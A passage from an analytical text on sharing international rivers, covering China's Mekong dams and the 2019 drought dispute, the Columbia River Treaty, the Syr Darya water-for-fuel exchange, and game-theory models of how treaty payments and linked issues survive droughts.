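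In return, China would have received a vote on its neighbours' projects, which can hardly affect its own water because they are downstream. Membership would also have brought goodwill and a right to navigate the lower river, though China gained navigation rights as far as northern Laos through a separate agreement with Laos, Myanmar and Thailand in 2000. The 1995 treaty did not provide for paying China to release water in the dry season or hold back floods, although the lower countries could benefit from both. Membership therefore offered China, which already controlled the flow, duties and very little compensation. Myanmar had less at stake because it supplies under 1 per cent of the water.

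China offered some data instead. From 2002 it sent the commission daily readings from two stations between 15 June and 15 October, and in 2013 it extended the period to 1 June through 31 October. The readings helped with flood warnings, but they did not cover the months when China supplies the largest share of the river's flow. China made exceptions in bad years such as 2016, when it released extra water from Jinghong, its dam furthest downstream, during a severe spring drought and shared the data afterwards. A joint study with the commission found that the release had raised the river and reduced salt in the delta.

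That same March, China launched the Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, a forum of all six countries. It offered the other five countries 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) in cheap loans and up to $10 billion in credit. The forum also supports smaller projects such as rural drinking water, which *Lancang-Mekong countries deepen water cooperation* (Chen, 2026) counts among the achievements of its first decade. This reversed the usual side payment because the upstream state offered the money, though mostly as loans. China kept full control of its dams, and no rule of the forum obliges it to consult anyone before building one.

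### The drought of 2019

The 2019 monsoon came late to the lower basin, and the Mekong fell to some of its lowest levels on record. In February 2020 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, blamed a lack of rain and said China had suffered too but had still released more water to help its neighbours.

Two months later Basist and Williams (2020), in *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin*, disputed this. Alan Basist worked for a consultancy called Eyes on Earth, and the US State Department had funded the study. Satellites pick up the faint microwaves that the ground gives off, which change when its surface is wet. Basist and Williams turned these readings into a wetness index for the river's basin above Chiang Saen, a gauge in northern Thailand just below China's dams. They then compared the index with the river's height at the gauge from 1997 to 2001, when the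 dams had little effect, and obtained this formula:

height in metres = 0.921 + 0.554w + 0.954w²

Here w is the average wetness over the current month and the two before it. The formula predicts a height of 2.4 metres for an index of 1 and 5.8 metres for an index of 2. The height rises faster than the index because dry soil absorbs water that would run off saturated soil. Basist and Williams applied the formula to later years and treated the difference between the predicted and measured heights as the effect of the dams.

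The predictions fitted well until large reservoirs opened upstream. After the Nuozhadu dam started generating power in 2012, the river was regularly lower than predicted in the wet season and higher in the dry season. By the formula, natural flow from China was above average in the 2019 wet season, but much of that water did not reach Chiang Saen. The Stimson Center drew a blunter conclusion in its commentary *New Evidence How China Turned Off the Mekong Tap*.

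The formula explained 89 per cent of the variation in the river's height, but most of that variation is seasonal. Its typical error for a single month was 67 centimetres. The study's most quoted figure, 126 metres of "missing" river height over 28 years, is also hard to interpret. It appears to be a sum of monthly differences, which would average about 38 centimetres. Moving water from the wet season to the dry season cannot explain this shortfall, because a given volume changes the height more when the river is low, so the dry-season gains should outweigh the wet-season losses. The shortfall must come from filling new reservoirs, changes to the riverbed, other water use or errors in the formula.

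China's government rejected the findings. Chinese researchers said in July 2020 that the reservoirs relieve droughts by adding water in the dry season. This is true but does not address the wet season of 2019. The Mekong River Commission replied in *Understanding the Mekong River's hydrological conditions* (2020) that Basist and Williams had not properly accounted for the complexities of rainfall and runoff. It agreed that dams had raised dry-season flows and cut wet-season flows, but noted that the effect weakens downstream.

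The table shows how quickly China's effect on the river's flow fades downstream. It is based on rounded average flows from before the large dams and on the assumption that China adds 1,000 cubic metres a second in March and holds back the same amount in August. Kratie is a Cambodian town upstream of the Tonle Sap and the delta.

| Gauge | March flow (m³/s) | Change in March | August flow (m³/s) | Change in August |
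|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang Saen, Thailand | 830 | +120% | 6,500 | −15% |
| Kratie, Cambodia | 2,300 | +43% | 35,500 | −3% |

China's dams can therefore make a drought much worse in northern Thailand and Laos, but in August most of Cambodia's water comes from rain that falls south of China. The percentages would have been higher in 2019, when the river was already low, and even a small loss matters when the Tonle Sap is barely filling. But the failed monsoon must have been the main cause of the drought in Cambodia and the delta.

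Later work supports the study's account of the dams more strongly than it supports the headlines about the study. A critique in The Quint's *Did China Turn Off Lower Mekong* found no definitive proof that China was responsible and no sign that the study had been peer reviewed, but judged its main technical findings consistent with earlier research. According to the Stimson Center's *Consultative processes lead to more accurate monitoring of the Mekong*, Eyes on Earth then revised its model after consulting other specialists and again found that China's dams had held back a natural wet-season rise between July and November 2019. This is somewhat reassuring, although the same team produced both results.

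Vu and colleagues provided a more independent check in *Satellite Observations Reveal 13 Years of Reservoir Filling Strategies* (2022), using satellites to estimate how much water the ten largest Chinese reservoirs held each month from 2008 to 2020. They found that the drought of 2019 and 2020 only marginally affected how China ran the two biggest. The operators seem to have filled their reservoirs in the wet season much as usual. This makes it unlikely that China was deliberately trying to dry out its neighbours, but it also means that China did not adjust its routine when they were short of water.

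In a joint study agreed on in late 2019, the commission and a Chinese-led research centre attributed the low flows of 2019 to 2021 to both the climate and dams, including dams that reduce the flood-season flow, the Bangkok Tribune reported. This was a useful concession from the Chinese side, because the countries no longer had to argue about whether the dams had changed the river.

### What monitoring from outside changed

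In December 2020 the Stimson Center and Eyes on Earth launched the Mekong Dam Monitor, a public website that tracks the reservoirs by satellite. Analysts find the edge of the water in an image, read its height from a terrain map and calculate how full the reservoir is. The Stimson Center's *Methods and Processes* explains that they publish their methods so that anyone can check the results.

The monitor proved useful almost immediately. Around the start of 2021, the river at Chiang Saen fell sharply because Jinghong had cut its releases by nearly half. China notified its neighbours on 5 January, shortly after the monitor's staff reported the drop, and attributed the cut to power-line maintenance. China had launched its own data website a few weeks earlier, but Grünwald (2021), in *Lancang-Mekong Cooperation*, found that the website did not explain the fluctuations that continued after the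 maintenance, which damaged trust in the forum.

China was also sharing more data by then. In August 2020, four months after the Eyes on Earth study, its premier promised to share it year-round, and China began doing so that November. The study probably hastened this, since for eighteen years China had refused to share dry-season data except in emergencies. But the drought had already put pressure on China, which also wanted its own forum to look better than the American-backed projects.

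The new data came from the same two stations. A gauge below the last dam measures water that has already left China. It gives farmers and boat operators in northern Thailand a day or so of warning, but does not show how much water the reservoirs hold or what the operators will do next. Satellites can show how much water the reservoirs hold, usually some days late, but not when the operators plan to release it. A public record of the reservoirs also gives downstream states no right to a different release schedule, and the operators still fill the reservoirs in the wet season and empty them in the dry season.

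The commission has also had trouble getting this information from its own members. It has urged both them and China to share more data on how they operate their dams, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Mekong River Commission Calls for Improved Hydropower Data Sharing*. A treaty that requires consultation before construction does not guarantee that members will share data once a dam is running.

Báo Đầu tư's *Việt Nam* (2026) reported that Vietnam asked China in November 2026 for more monitoring stations and real-time information on reservoir operations. Water ministers and officials from all six countries met in Hanoi on 19 November, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Hợp tác Mekong* (2026). Chi Tue's *Ký kết chia sẻ dữ liệu thủy văn sông Mekong* (2026) reported the same day that the six had signed a memorandum on sharing hydrological data. China can accept a memorandum more easily than the 1995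 treaty, but can also more easily let it lapse, as India found with the Brahmaputra. The memorandum would help the downstream countries most if it gave them advance notice of planned releases, which satellites cannot provide.

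## Paying the upstream state: the Columbia and the Syr Darya

The 1995 Mekong treaty included no payment to China for releasing water when its neighbours needed it. Downstream states have paid for that service on two other rivers. The United States pays Canada, mostly in electricity, to store the Columbia's spring flood and release it later. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan promised Kyrgyzstan coal and gas for holding the Syr Darya's water until summer. The Columbia treaty has been in force since 1964, but the Syr Darya agreement of 1998 broke down within a few years.

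### Half of the added power

The Columbia rises in British Columbia and reaches the Pacific between Washington and Oregon. According to *The Columbia River Treaty* (Wiley, 2026), about 40 per cent of its water originates in Canada, much of it as snow that melts in late spring. In 1948 a spring flood killed more than 50 people and destroyed Vanport, then Oregon's second-largest city. Every year the melt also brought more water than the turbines at the American dams could take, so potential electricity was lost. By winter, when people most needed power, the river was low.

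Reservoirs in Canada could help with both problems. Operators would empty them over the winter, making room for the next flood, and the released water would run through a chain of American dams, now eleven, with a combined drop of about 350 metres. A million acre-feet that would have spilled past their turbines in June can generate roughly a billion kilowatt-hours if it arrives in winter instead.

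Canada had no storage dams on the Columbia when the talks began, but it could refuse to build any, and it could threaten to divert part of the river. The Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 left each country in control of the water on its own side of the border, which was close to the Harmon doctrine. In the 1950s Andrew McNaughton, who led the Canadian members of the two countries' joint water commission, proposed diverting part of the Columbia into the Fraser, which reaches the sea in Canada. The plan would have been very expensive, but the treaty made it hard for the United States to argue that it was illegal.

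Canada and the United States signed the Columbia River Treaty in January 1961. Canada agreed to build three dams, Duncan, Keenleyside and Mica, with 15.5 million acre-feet of storage that the two countries would coordinate to generate power. In return, the United States would pay for flood protection and give Canada half of the extra electricity.

Engineers calculate that half by modeling how much power the American system could produce with and without the Canadian storage, then dividing the difference by two. If the estimates were 610 average megawatts apart, Canada would receive 305. (An average megawatt is one megawatt running all year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours.) They do the same for peak capacity. The Government of B.C.'s *agreement in principle* page explains that the share does not depend on how the United States actually runs its dams. If American operators let water bypass the turbines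 to help young salmon reach the sea, Canada still gets the same amount. Otherwise the United States could reduce Canada's share by changing how it runs its dams.

Planners in the 1960s expected the share to shrink. As the region added other power plants, it would be able to reduce their output during the spring flood and use hydropower instead, so storing the floodwater would be worth less.

B.C.'s premier, W. A. C. Bennett, preferred cash to electricity, and his quarrel with the federal government over this helped delay the treaty until 1964. The province then sold its share of the treaty power for the first 30 years to a group of American utilities for about US$254 million, which went towards building the dams. The United States also paid $64.4 million for 60 years of flood control. Advance payment helps an upstream state finance its dams, but it leaves the buyer unable to withhold the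 money if the seller breaks its promise. The Americans had little reason to worry about this with Canada, but Egypt or Pakistan would have been much more reluctant to pay an upstream neighbour 30 years ahead.

### The flooded valleys

The reservoirs flooded towns and farmland in B.C.'s valley bottoms, and more than 2,000 people had to move. Revenue from the power goes into the province's general budget, so the people who lost land did not automatically share in it. Decades later, residents were still asking for help with access to farmland, irrigation and dikes, according to the Government of B.C.'s *Columbia River Treaty News*.

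Nobody consulted the region's Indigenous peoples before the flooding. In 2023 B.C. agreed to give the Ktunaxa, Secwépemc and Syilx Okanagan nations each 5 per cent of the power revenue for four years. These nations also have seats on the Canadian negotiating team. The Sinixt, whom Canada declared extinct in the 1950s, have no seat, although a 2021 Supreme Court ruling acknowledged that they still exist, according to the Revelstoke Mountaineer's *Columbia River Treaty renegotiation focused on Canadian flexibility for management*.

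Canada also gave up land for an American dam. The Kootenay, a tributary of the Columbia, crosses the border into Montana and later returns to Canada. The reservoir behind Libby Dam extends 42 miles into British Columbia. The United States did not pay for that land, but Canada kept the flood protection and extra power it gained where the river re-enters the country.

The treaty still affects the valleys in dry years. In the summer and autumn of 2023, the Arrow Lakes reservoir behind Keenleyside Dam fell extremely low because of drought and because B.C. made the releases it owed the United States. The low water added to local demands for more control over the dams.

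### The 2024 terms and the 2025 pause

The treaty has no expiry date, but its flood-control terms were set to change automatically after 60 years (Bankes 2026, *Continuing Implementation of Revisions to the Columbia River Treaty*). From September 2024, the United States would have to use its own reservoirs, emptying them more deeply and more often, before it could call on Canada for more storage, and it would have to pay for Canada's losses. Negotiations began in 2018, and the two countries reached an agreement in principle in July 2024.

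| | Original treaty | 2024 agreement in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Planned flood storage (million acre-feet) | 8.95 | 3.6 |
| Payment for flood storage | $64.4 million in advance for 60 years | $37.6 million a year until 2044, rising with inflation |
| Canada's power share | Half of the calculated gain | 305 average megawatts at first, falling to 225 by 2033–34 |
| Storage coordinated for power (million acre-feet) | 15.5 | 15.5, of which Canada may withdraw up to 5 |
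| Water for salmon (million acre-feet) | None | 1, or 1.5 in dry years |
| Payment for irrigation, navigation and other benefits | None | $16.6 million a year, rising with inflation |

Canada got a much higher price for flood control. The original payment of $64.4 million is worth about $650 million in 2024 prices. Spread over 60 years at 3 per cent real interest, that is about $23 million a year, or $2.6 million for each million acre-feet of storage. The new price is $10.4 million, four times as much. Cities and industries have grown on land that the Canadian dams protect, so the United States now has more to lose without that protection.

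Canada accepted a smaller share of the power, with an initial cut that Wiley puts at 37 per cent. At an assumed 5 US cents a kilowatt-hour, 305 average megawatts are worth about $134 million a year and 225 about $99 million, so electricity remains the larger payment. But the fixed schedule removed the risk that Canada would receive even less under the old formula. The Government of B.C. says that, depending on the assumptions, Canada's share could have fallen to zero by the end of the 2020s or continued at a lower level.

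The governments put some of these terms into effect without waiting for a new treaty, by exchanging diplomatic notes between September and November 2024. The power schedule runs until 2044, but the flood arrangement lasts only three years. Canada's right to withdraw storage and the $16.6 million payment depend on a new treaty. Any change to the treaty's text needs the US Senate's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Columbia River Treaty*. *The Modernization of the Columbia River Treaty* (Bankes 2025), which examines the notes, argues that this sequence put power, flood control and American economic interests ahead of ecosystems and Canada's priorities. That seems right, although the power deal also guaranteed B.C. an income for twenty years.

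The United States paused the talks in March 2025, while President Trump was escalating a trade war with Canada and threatening its sovereignty (Baumhardt, *US pauses Columbia River water-sharing negotiations with Canada amid Trump threats*, 2025). Adrian Dix, the B.C. minister responsible for the treaty, said that new administrations often review such talks and that the Trump administration had not formally suspended them (My Kootenay Now, *Canadians remain ready for United States’ return to Columbia River Treaty negotiations*). B.C.'s premier, David Eby, was more worried. He hinted that the United States might stop delivering the electricity it owed, according to Wildsight's *Columbia River Treaty leaders urge patience and resolve* (2025).

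If that happened, Canada could respond by running its dams for its own benefit. Each country on the Columbia still supplies something every year that the other values. Pakistan can't respond to India in a similar way, because it finished its part of the Indus bargain in the 1970s.

B.C.'s website describes the talks as paused. Wiley, who works for an association of American ports and shippers, wrote in January 2026 that negotiators were still settling details, but neither government appears to have announced a new round since the pause. The 1964 treaty therefore remains in force with the interim changes, and either country must give ten years' notice to end it.

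The interim flood arrangement runs out in September 2027, and Congress has to fund it, as an opinion article in The Spokesman-Review pointed out in October 2025. If the arrangement lapses, B.C. will lose $37.6 million a year and the United States will have to empty its own reservoirs further each spring. American utilities already have their cheaper power terms, so flood protection is probably the best reason for the United States to return to the talks.

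### Summer water for winter fuel

The Syr Darya's main source, the Naryn, rises in the mountains of Kyrgyzstan. The Syr Darya flows through Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Kazakhstan towards the Aral Sea. About 74 per cent of its average flow of 37.2 cubic kilometres a year comes from Kyrgyzstan, according to *Water sharing agreements sustainable to reduced flows* (Ambec, Dinar and McKinney, 2013).

In the 1970s Soviet engineers built the Toktogul dam on the Naryn, with about 14 cubic kilometres of usable storage, mainly to water cotton downstream. The dam released most of its water in summer, and the electricity this generated went into a regional grid. In winter, when Kyrgyzstan needed heat, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan sent it coal, oil and gas. Moscow planned the water and the fuel together, so the republics did not have to bargain over the exchange.

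After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan began charging world prices for fuel. Kyrgyzstan could not afford enough, and many households switched to electric heating. The government therefore saved water in summer and released it through Toktogul's turbines in winter. Downstream farmers lost irrigation water when they needed it, and winter releases caused floods where ice had narrowed the channel.

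The three countries tried to restore the exchange with an agreement signed in Bishkek in March 1998. According to Ambec and colleagues, Kyrgyzstan would release 3.25 cubic kilometres of water in the irrigation season and supply its neighbours with 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours of summer electricity. In return, Kazakhstan would provide coal worth $22 million, and Uzbekistan gas and electricity worth $48.5 million.

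The countries had to negotiate the amounts each year. The promised release was only 1.3 cubic kilometres in 2000 and 2.5 in 2001. In wet years, farmers downstream needed less water from Toktogul, so their governments wanted to buy less and send less fuel, but Kyrgyzstan still needed as much fuel for the winter. Negotiators also often reached a deal after the irrigation season had started. Kyrgyzstan then had to release water in summer in return for fuel it would mostly need the next winter, and the fuel sometimes came late or fell short. Since it could not recover the water, Kyrgyzstan protected itself by generating more power at Toktogul in winter, which left less water for its neighbours the following summer.

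No court or guarantor existed to deal with these problems. In 2001 Kyrgyzstan passed a law that treated water as something it could charge for, which its neighbours rejected. Uzbekistan increasingly preferred separate deals, and by the mid-2000s the countries had largely stopped using the 1998 agreement. Kazakhstan later built a reservoir at Koksaray, near the lower river, to catch winter floods and save the water for summer. The reservoir improved its position if talks failed, but it was an expensive way to store water that Toktogul could already hold.

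### Kambarata-1

A second dam could reduce the conflict between heating and irrigation. Kambarata-1, a planned 1,860-megawatt plant on the Naryn above Toktogul, would release water to generate electricity in winter. Toktogul would store that water for the summer.

Soviet planners had already considered the dam, but Kyrgyzstan could not pay for it alone, and Uzbekistan opposed large upstream dams until its president Islam Karimov died in 2016. In January 2023 the energy ministers of Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan agreed to pursue it together. Under the plan they advanced in 2024, Kyrgyzstan would own 34 per cent of the project company and each neighbour 33 per cent. The neighbours would help raise the money, more than $4 billion by recent estimates, and buy some of the electricity. The World Bank has supported the preparations.

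Joint ownership gives the downstream states a say in how the plant runs and a return on their money. It also commits them for decades, whereas the 1998 agreement let them reconsider every year. The new plant would make it cheaper for Kyrgyzstan to save water for the summer, but Kyrgyzstan would still control Toktogul and would not be obliged to save the water, so the three countries would still need a schedule for releases.

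While they wait for the dam, the three countries have gone back to seasonal exchanges. Since 2021, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan have supplied Kyrgyzstan with electricity in the cold months, and Kyrgyzstan has returned it in summer. This is simpler than trading water for coal because electricity can flow both ways over the same lines.

### Which payments survive a drought

States are most likely to quarrel over shared water when there is too little of it. Ambec and colleagues cite a count of complaints about droughts and floods on international rivers between 1950 and 2005, in which 106 of 112 concerned droughts. The 1994 treaty between Israel and Jordan covered many possible shortages but not a long and severe one, and during the 1998–2000 drought Israel announced that it would have to reduce Jordan's supply.

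Ambec and colleagues study this problem by extending Ambec and Sprumont's model to rivers whose flow varies. The states agree on releases and payments before they know how much water will come. Once it arrives, each upstream state can deliver what it promised and collect its payment, or keep the water and go unpaid. It will deliver only if the payment is at least what the promised water is worth to its own users. The water is worth more to them in a drought, because the state has to take it from more important uses.

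In the earlier example, U had ten units of water and sold seven to D for between 24.5 and 73.5 million dollars a year. Suppose U has promised those seven units whatever the flow, and the flow falls to eight. If U defaults, it keeps all eight units, worth 48 million. If it complies, it keeps one unit, worth 9.5 million, and receives the payment, for a total of 34 million with the lowest payment or 83 million with the highest. The table shows U's payoff at several flows, and includes a payment of 49 million, which splits the gain at normal flow equally.

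| Flow | U complies, paid 24.5 | U complies, paid 49 | U complies, paid 73.5 | U defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 74.5 | 99 | 50 |
| 9 | 42.5 | 67 | 91.5 | 49.5 |
| 8 | 34 | 58.5 | 83 | 48 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 49 | 73.5 | 45.5 |

At a flow of F, U needs a payment of at least 94.5 − 7F to comply. The lowest payment, 24.5, exactly covers U's loss in a normal year, so even a small drought makes default more attractive than complying.

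Ambec and colleagues prove more generally that, among agreements no group of states would reject, the upstream incremental solution survives the worst droughts. This solution gives each state the full value it adds to the states below it. An agreement that survived a worse drought would have to pay an upstream state even more. The states below would then get less than they could without that state, so they would reject the agreement. The downstream incremental solution, which covers only the upstream states' losses, is the first to fail.

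The highest payment, 73.5, also prevents wasteful defaults. It equals the full value of the seven units to D, so U will keep them only if they are worth more upstream.

This test is stricter than the earlier calculation, in which U lost future payments if it cheated. Ambec and colleagues assume that a state can default one year and negotiate a new deal the next, as happened on the Syr Darya. If a default would end cooperation for good, a lower payment may be enough to prevent it.

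### The Syr Darya in the model

For the Syr Darya, Ambec and colleagues estimate that D cubic kilometres of water generate electricity worth 10.9D − 0.032D² million dollars for Kyrgyzstan. The same water adds 538D − 22D² million dollars to the value of crops in Uzbekistan, or 540D − 23D² million in Kazakhstan. The first cubic kilometre is therefore worth about 50 times as much to the farmers as to the power plant. This gap creates a very wide range of acceptable payments if the two downstream countries share the water equally.

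| Year's agreement | Promised release (cubic km) | Lowest payment ($ million) | Highest payment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.25 | 33.3 | 1,633 |
| 2000 | 1.3 | 13.2 | 682 |
| 2001 | 2.5 | 25.5 | 1,277 |

Ambec and colleagues then compare these payments with Kyrgyzstan's losses from releasing the water, using river flows observed over a century. They write that the lowest payment would fall short of the loss about 40 per cent of the time, although their figures for past flows suggest more than half. The highest payment and the $70.5 million promised in 1998 would always cover the loss, which never exceeds $34.4 million.

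By this measure the 1998 agreement should have lasted, so an upstream default in a drought is not a good explanation of its collapse. The model leaves out more likely causes. It assumes that Kyrgyzstan is paid in full when it delivers the water, but its neighbours could fail to send the fuel. It also uses almost the same electricity price every year, so it does not capture how badly a government needs power when people have no other way to heat their homes.

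The highest payments are probably also much too high. Uzbekistan supplies about 6 cubic kilometres of the river's water. The model values the crops grown with that water at only $12.7 million, but the next cubic kilometre at over $500 million. But even a tenth of the estimated downstream gain would be $163 million, easily enough to pay Kyrgyzstan more than $70.5 million.

### Tying the terms to the flow

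A treaty can also reduce the temptation to default by lowering the amount of water owed in a drought. U always owes seven units under a fixed agreement, but under a proportional one it owes 70 per cent of whatever arrives. A contingent agreement sets a separate release and payment for each level of flow, so the countries could always choose the most valuable division, which with eight units is two for U and six for D. They could also fix U's share instead of D's, so that U keeps three units and passes on the rest.

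| Rule, at a flow of 8 | U keeps | D receives | Total benefit | Lowest payment at which U complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U releases 7 | 1 | 7 | 83 | 38.5 |
| U releases 70 per cent | 2.4 | 5.6 | 83.8 | 26.9 |
| U keeps 3 | 3 | 5 | 83 | 22.5 |
| Contingent | 2 | 6 | 84 | 30 |

The total benefit hardly changes, but the payment needed to keep U in the agreement does. With a proportional rule, a payment of 27 is enough for U in any drought. If U keeps a fixed three units, even the original 24.5 is enough, but D bears the whole shortage. This fits an earlier finding by Erik Ansink and Arjan Ruijs, reported by Ambec and colleagues, that when the gains are split equally, proportional agreements last better than those with a fixed release, but not as well as those that fix the upstream state's own use.

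Proportional sharing does not fully solve the problem, because the payment stays the same whatever the flow. Ambec and colleagues prove that the upstream incremental solution is again the most durable choice. Only a contingent agreement always allows terms that no state gains by breaking. At a flow of eight, for example, U would comply for a payment of at least 30 and D would pay up to 66, so any payment in that range works.

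The payment may have to rise in a drought, which could be hard to defend at home. If D normally pays the minimum of 24.5 for seven units, it must pay at least 30 for six in the dry year. A higher payment in normal years, such as 49, avoids this because D could pay the same amount in both years.

In wet years, the downstream state may have reason to abandon a fixed agreement. If 13 units arrive, U can use only ten, so D gets three for free. D gains only 36 by receiving seven units instead of three, so it would rather stop paying than give U 49. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan had a similar reason to buy less of Toktogul's water in wet years. Kyrgyzstan still needed fuel in those years, so a contract might have combined a fixed payment for keeping storage available with a variable payment for the water released.

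Contingent terms also need a measurement that neither side can manipulate. The level of Toktogul partly reflects how much water Kyrgyzstan used the winter before, so a treaty based on that level would let Kyrgyzstan create its own shortage. The inflow above the reservoir would be a better measure. The Columbia treaty similarly bases Canada's share on potential output so that American operators cannot change the share.

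### Durable terms and fair terms

The most durable payment gives the upstream state the entire gain from cooperation, which leaves the downstream state no better off than it would be without a treaty. The downstream government would have little reason to defend such a treaty at home. The opposite solution respects the downstream state's claim to the water but gives the upstream state no protection in a drought.

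In *Hot Stuff*, an earlier version of this work, Ambec and Dinar (2010) look for a compromise in which no state should end up better off than if it could use all the water it wanted, since scarcity means the others cannot have that much either. Within this limit, the agreement should still favour the states furthest upstream.

The cap also deals with a problem on rivers shared by more than two countries. Suppose three countries each gain a(12 − a) from using a units of water, and control 4, 6 and 2 units in order from the source. The upstream incremental solution gives the middle country 44, although unlimited water would be worth only 36 to it. The first and third countries get 52 between them. They would reject the agreement because they could get 54 by trading one unit past the middle country, which already has all the water it wants.

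But the cap makes the agreement somewhat less durable. In another of Ambec and Dinar's examples, the country at the source controls 80 units and sells 20. The lowest payment for them is 600, and the capped payment is 800. If the country's supply falls to 70, it gets 4,350 if it complies for a payment of 600 and 4,550 if it defaults. With a payment of 800, it gets 4,550 either way, so the agreement just survives, but a slightly worse drought would break it. Without the cap, the payment could be 900, which would let the agreement survive a somewhat worse drought.

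The cap would be much more damaging if applied to U and D. In a normal year, U could want at most ten units of water, which are worth 50 to it. U could therefore receive no more than 50, which would lower the payment back to 24.5 and make a fixed release fail in any drought.

Dividing the gain equally does much better, because with a payment of 49, U complies in every drought in which it has seven units to deliver, and D still gains 24.5 in a normal year. To keep its promise, U needs only enough of the gain to cover the worst shortage the two countries expect. By Ambec and colleagues' figures, Kyrgyzstan's $70.5 million met that condition but gave the country only about 2 per cent of the estimated gain, which may help explain why it kept asking for better terms.

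The Columbia treaty gave Canada half of the added power. That split was easy to explain and gave both countries something to lose if the treaty ended, but people still disagreed about whether it was fair. By the 2010s, American utilities thought they were sending Canada too much electricity, while many people in British Columbia's flooded valleys thought the payments had never made up for their losses.

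## Trading one issue for another: the United States and Mexico, Turkey and Syria

British Columbia could sell its storage because American utilities had money and electricity to offer in return. Many downstream states have little of either, but they may control something else that their neighbour wants. The United States is upstream of Mexico on the Colorado and partly downstream of it on the Rio Grande, and in 1944 the two countries agreed on how to share both rivers in one treaty. Turkey is upstream of Syria on the Euphrates and downstream of it on the Orontes, but Syria refused for decades to discuss the two rivers together. Instead, it used its support for an armed Kurdish group inside Turkey to bargain.

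### Joining two one-sided games

Suppose state A is upstream of state B on one river, and B is upstream of A on another. Each year, the upstream state on each river can release some water in the dry season or keep it. Releasing the water costs the upstream state 2 million dollars and is worth 5 million downstream. On the first river alone, A has no reason to release anything unless B pays. Repeating the decision every year doesn't change this, because B makes no decision on that river that could reward or punish A. Likewise, on the second river alone, B has no reason to release anything unless A pays.

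The table shows the payoffs when the two states treat both rivers as one game. Each cell lists A's payoff and then B's, in millions of dollars a year.

| | B releases water | B keeps water |
|---|---|---|
| A releases water | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| A keeps water | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Both states would rather have 3 than nothing. But each saves 2 by keeping its own water, whatever the other does, so in a single year neither would release any. Repetition can solve this prisoner's dilemma. If each state stops releasing water once the other has cheated, a state that cheats saves 2 once and loses 3 in every later year. Both will then keep the agreement, without either paying the other, if they value next year's money at least 40 per cent as highly as this year's.

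In *Interconnected games and international environmental problems*, Folmer, van Mouche and Ragland (1993) introduced this idea as an alternative to financial side payments. They distinguished direct sum games, which combine games that countries play once, from tensor games, which combine repeated ones. In a tensor game, a country can make its choice on one issue depend on what its neighbour did earlier on another.

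Bennett, Ragland and Yolles (1998) then applied the approach to river basins. When countries negotiate over a single river, the victim of upstream use or pollution tends to pay. Bennett and colleagues disliked this because it contradicts the principle that the polluter should pay and can make the victim's government look weak.

Bennett and colleagues recommended linking issues with payoffs of similar size. Suppose B's water costs it only 1 to release and is worth only 1.5 to A. A would then lose 0.5 a year from the full exchange and would refuse it. If A instead released half of its water, at a cost of 1, A would gain 0.5 a year and B would gain 1.5. But A would save 1 by cheating and lose only 0.5 a year afterwards, so it would keep the deal only if it valued next year's money at least two thirds as highly as this year's.

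Just and Netanyahu (2000) argue in *The importance of structure in linking games* that linking is often unnecessary. They compared the payoffs two countries can reach by linking issues with those they can reach by settling each issue separately, and found considerable overlap. If both countries gain from full cooperation on each issue, two separate agreements can work just as well. Linking helps when a country accepts a loss on one issue in return for a larger gain on another, as A and B both do here.

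The threat of retaliation protects this exchange, but carrying out the threat can destroy the exchange. Suppose a drought raises B's cost of releasing water from 2 to 6 for one year. B will then keep its promise only if it values next year's money at least two thirds as highly as this year's. If B defaults and A retaliates, farmers on the other river lose their water as well, even if that river has had plenty of rain.

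### The 1944 treaty

The Colorado flows from the western United States into north-western Mexico. The Rio Grande forms the border between Mexico and Texas, and much of the water in its lower reaches comes from Mexican tributaries. The *Treaty between the United States of America and Mexico* (1944) covers the Colorado and the Rio Grande below Fort Quitman, Texas, downstream of the stretch whose water the two countries had divided in 1906. The Congressional Research Service's *1944 U.S.-Mexico Water Treaty* (2026) sets out the main obligations.

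| | Colorado | Rio Grande |
|---|---|---|
| Who delivers | United States | Mexico, from six tributaries |
| Amount | 1.5 million acre-feet a year, or up to 1.7 million when there is a surplus | One third of the tributaries' flow, averaging at least 350,000 acre-feet a year |
| Period for measuring compliance | One year | Five years, with a minimum of 1.75 million acre-feet |
| In an extraordinary drought | Deliveries fall in proportion to American water use | Mexico makes up the shortfall in the next five years |

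Mexico got a better share of the Colorado by linking it to the Rio Grande, according to Frisvold and Caswell's *Transboundary water management* (2000), which draws on Ragland's doctoral research. This is plausible. The United States had insisted in 1906 that it owed Mexico nothing, and by 1944 the Hoover Dam let it store more than a year of the Colorado's flow, but Texas farmers wanted a secure supply from the Rio Grande's Mexican tributaries. Mexico ended up with more than four times as much water as it promised to deliver. The volumes alone do not show who got the better bargain, because water was worth different amounts on the two rivers.

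The exchange benefited both countries but not every region. Texans gained from the treaty, but the American share of the Colorado shrank, and California's senators opposed ratification. In Mexico, the north-west receives the Colorado water, while farmers in Chihuahua and other states along the Rio Grande's tributaries have to give up water for Texas.

The two drought rules also differ. If drought forced American users of the Colorado to cut their consumption by 10 per cent, the United States would owe Mexico 1.35 million acre-feet that year and would not have to make up the shortfall later. If drought on the Rio Grande left Mexico 500,000 acre-feet short over five years, Mexico would owe 2.25 million acre-feet over the next five. The treaty does not define "extraordinary drought" for either river.

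Mexico has some protection. It can use wet years to make up for dry ones within the five-year period, and the treaty cancels its debt if the American share of storage in the two large border reservoirs, Amistad and Falcon, fills up. A large enough storm can therefore clear the debt even after years of insufficient deliveries.

### Salt, sewage and treaty minutes

The treaty created the International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC), with a section from each country, to carry it out. The commission records its decisions in minutes, which bind both countries once the governments approve them. According to Know Your Water News, an American website, minutes implement the treaty and do not amend it. The difference can be small, since minutes in 2012 and 2017 reduced Colorado deliveries to Mexico under specified conditions and let Mexico store water in American reservoirs. But minutes have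 allowed the countries to adapt to a drier river without asking the US Senate to approve a new treaty.

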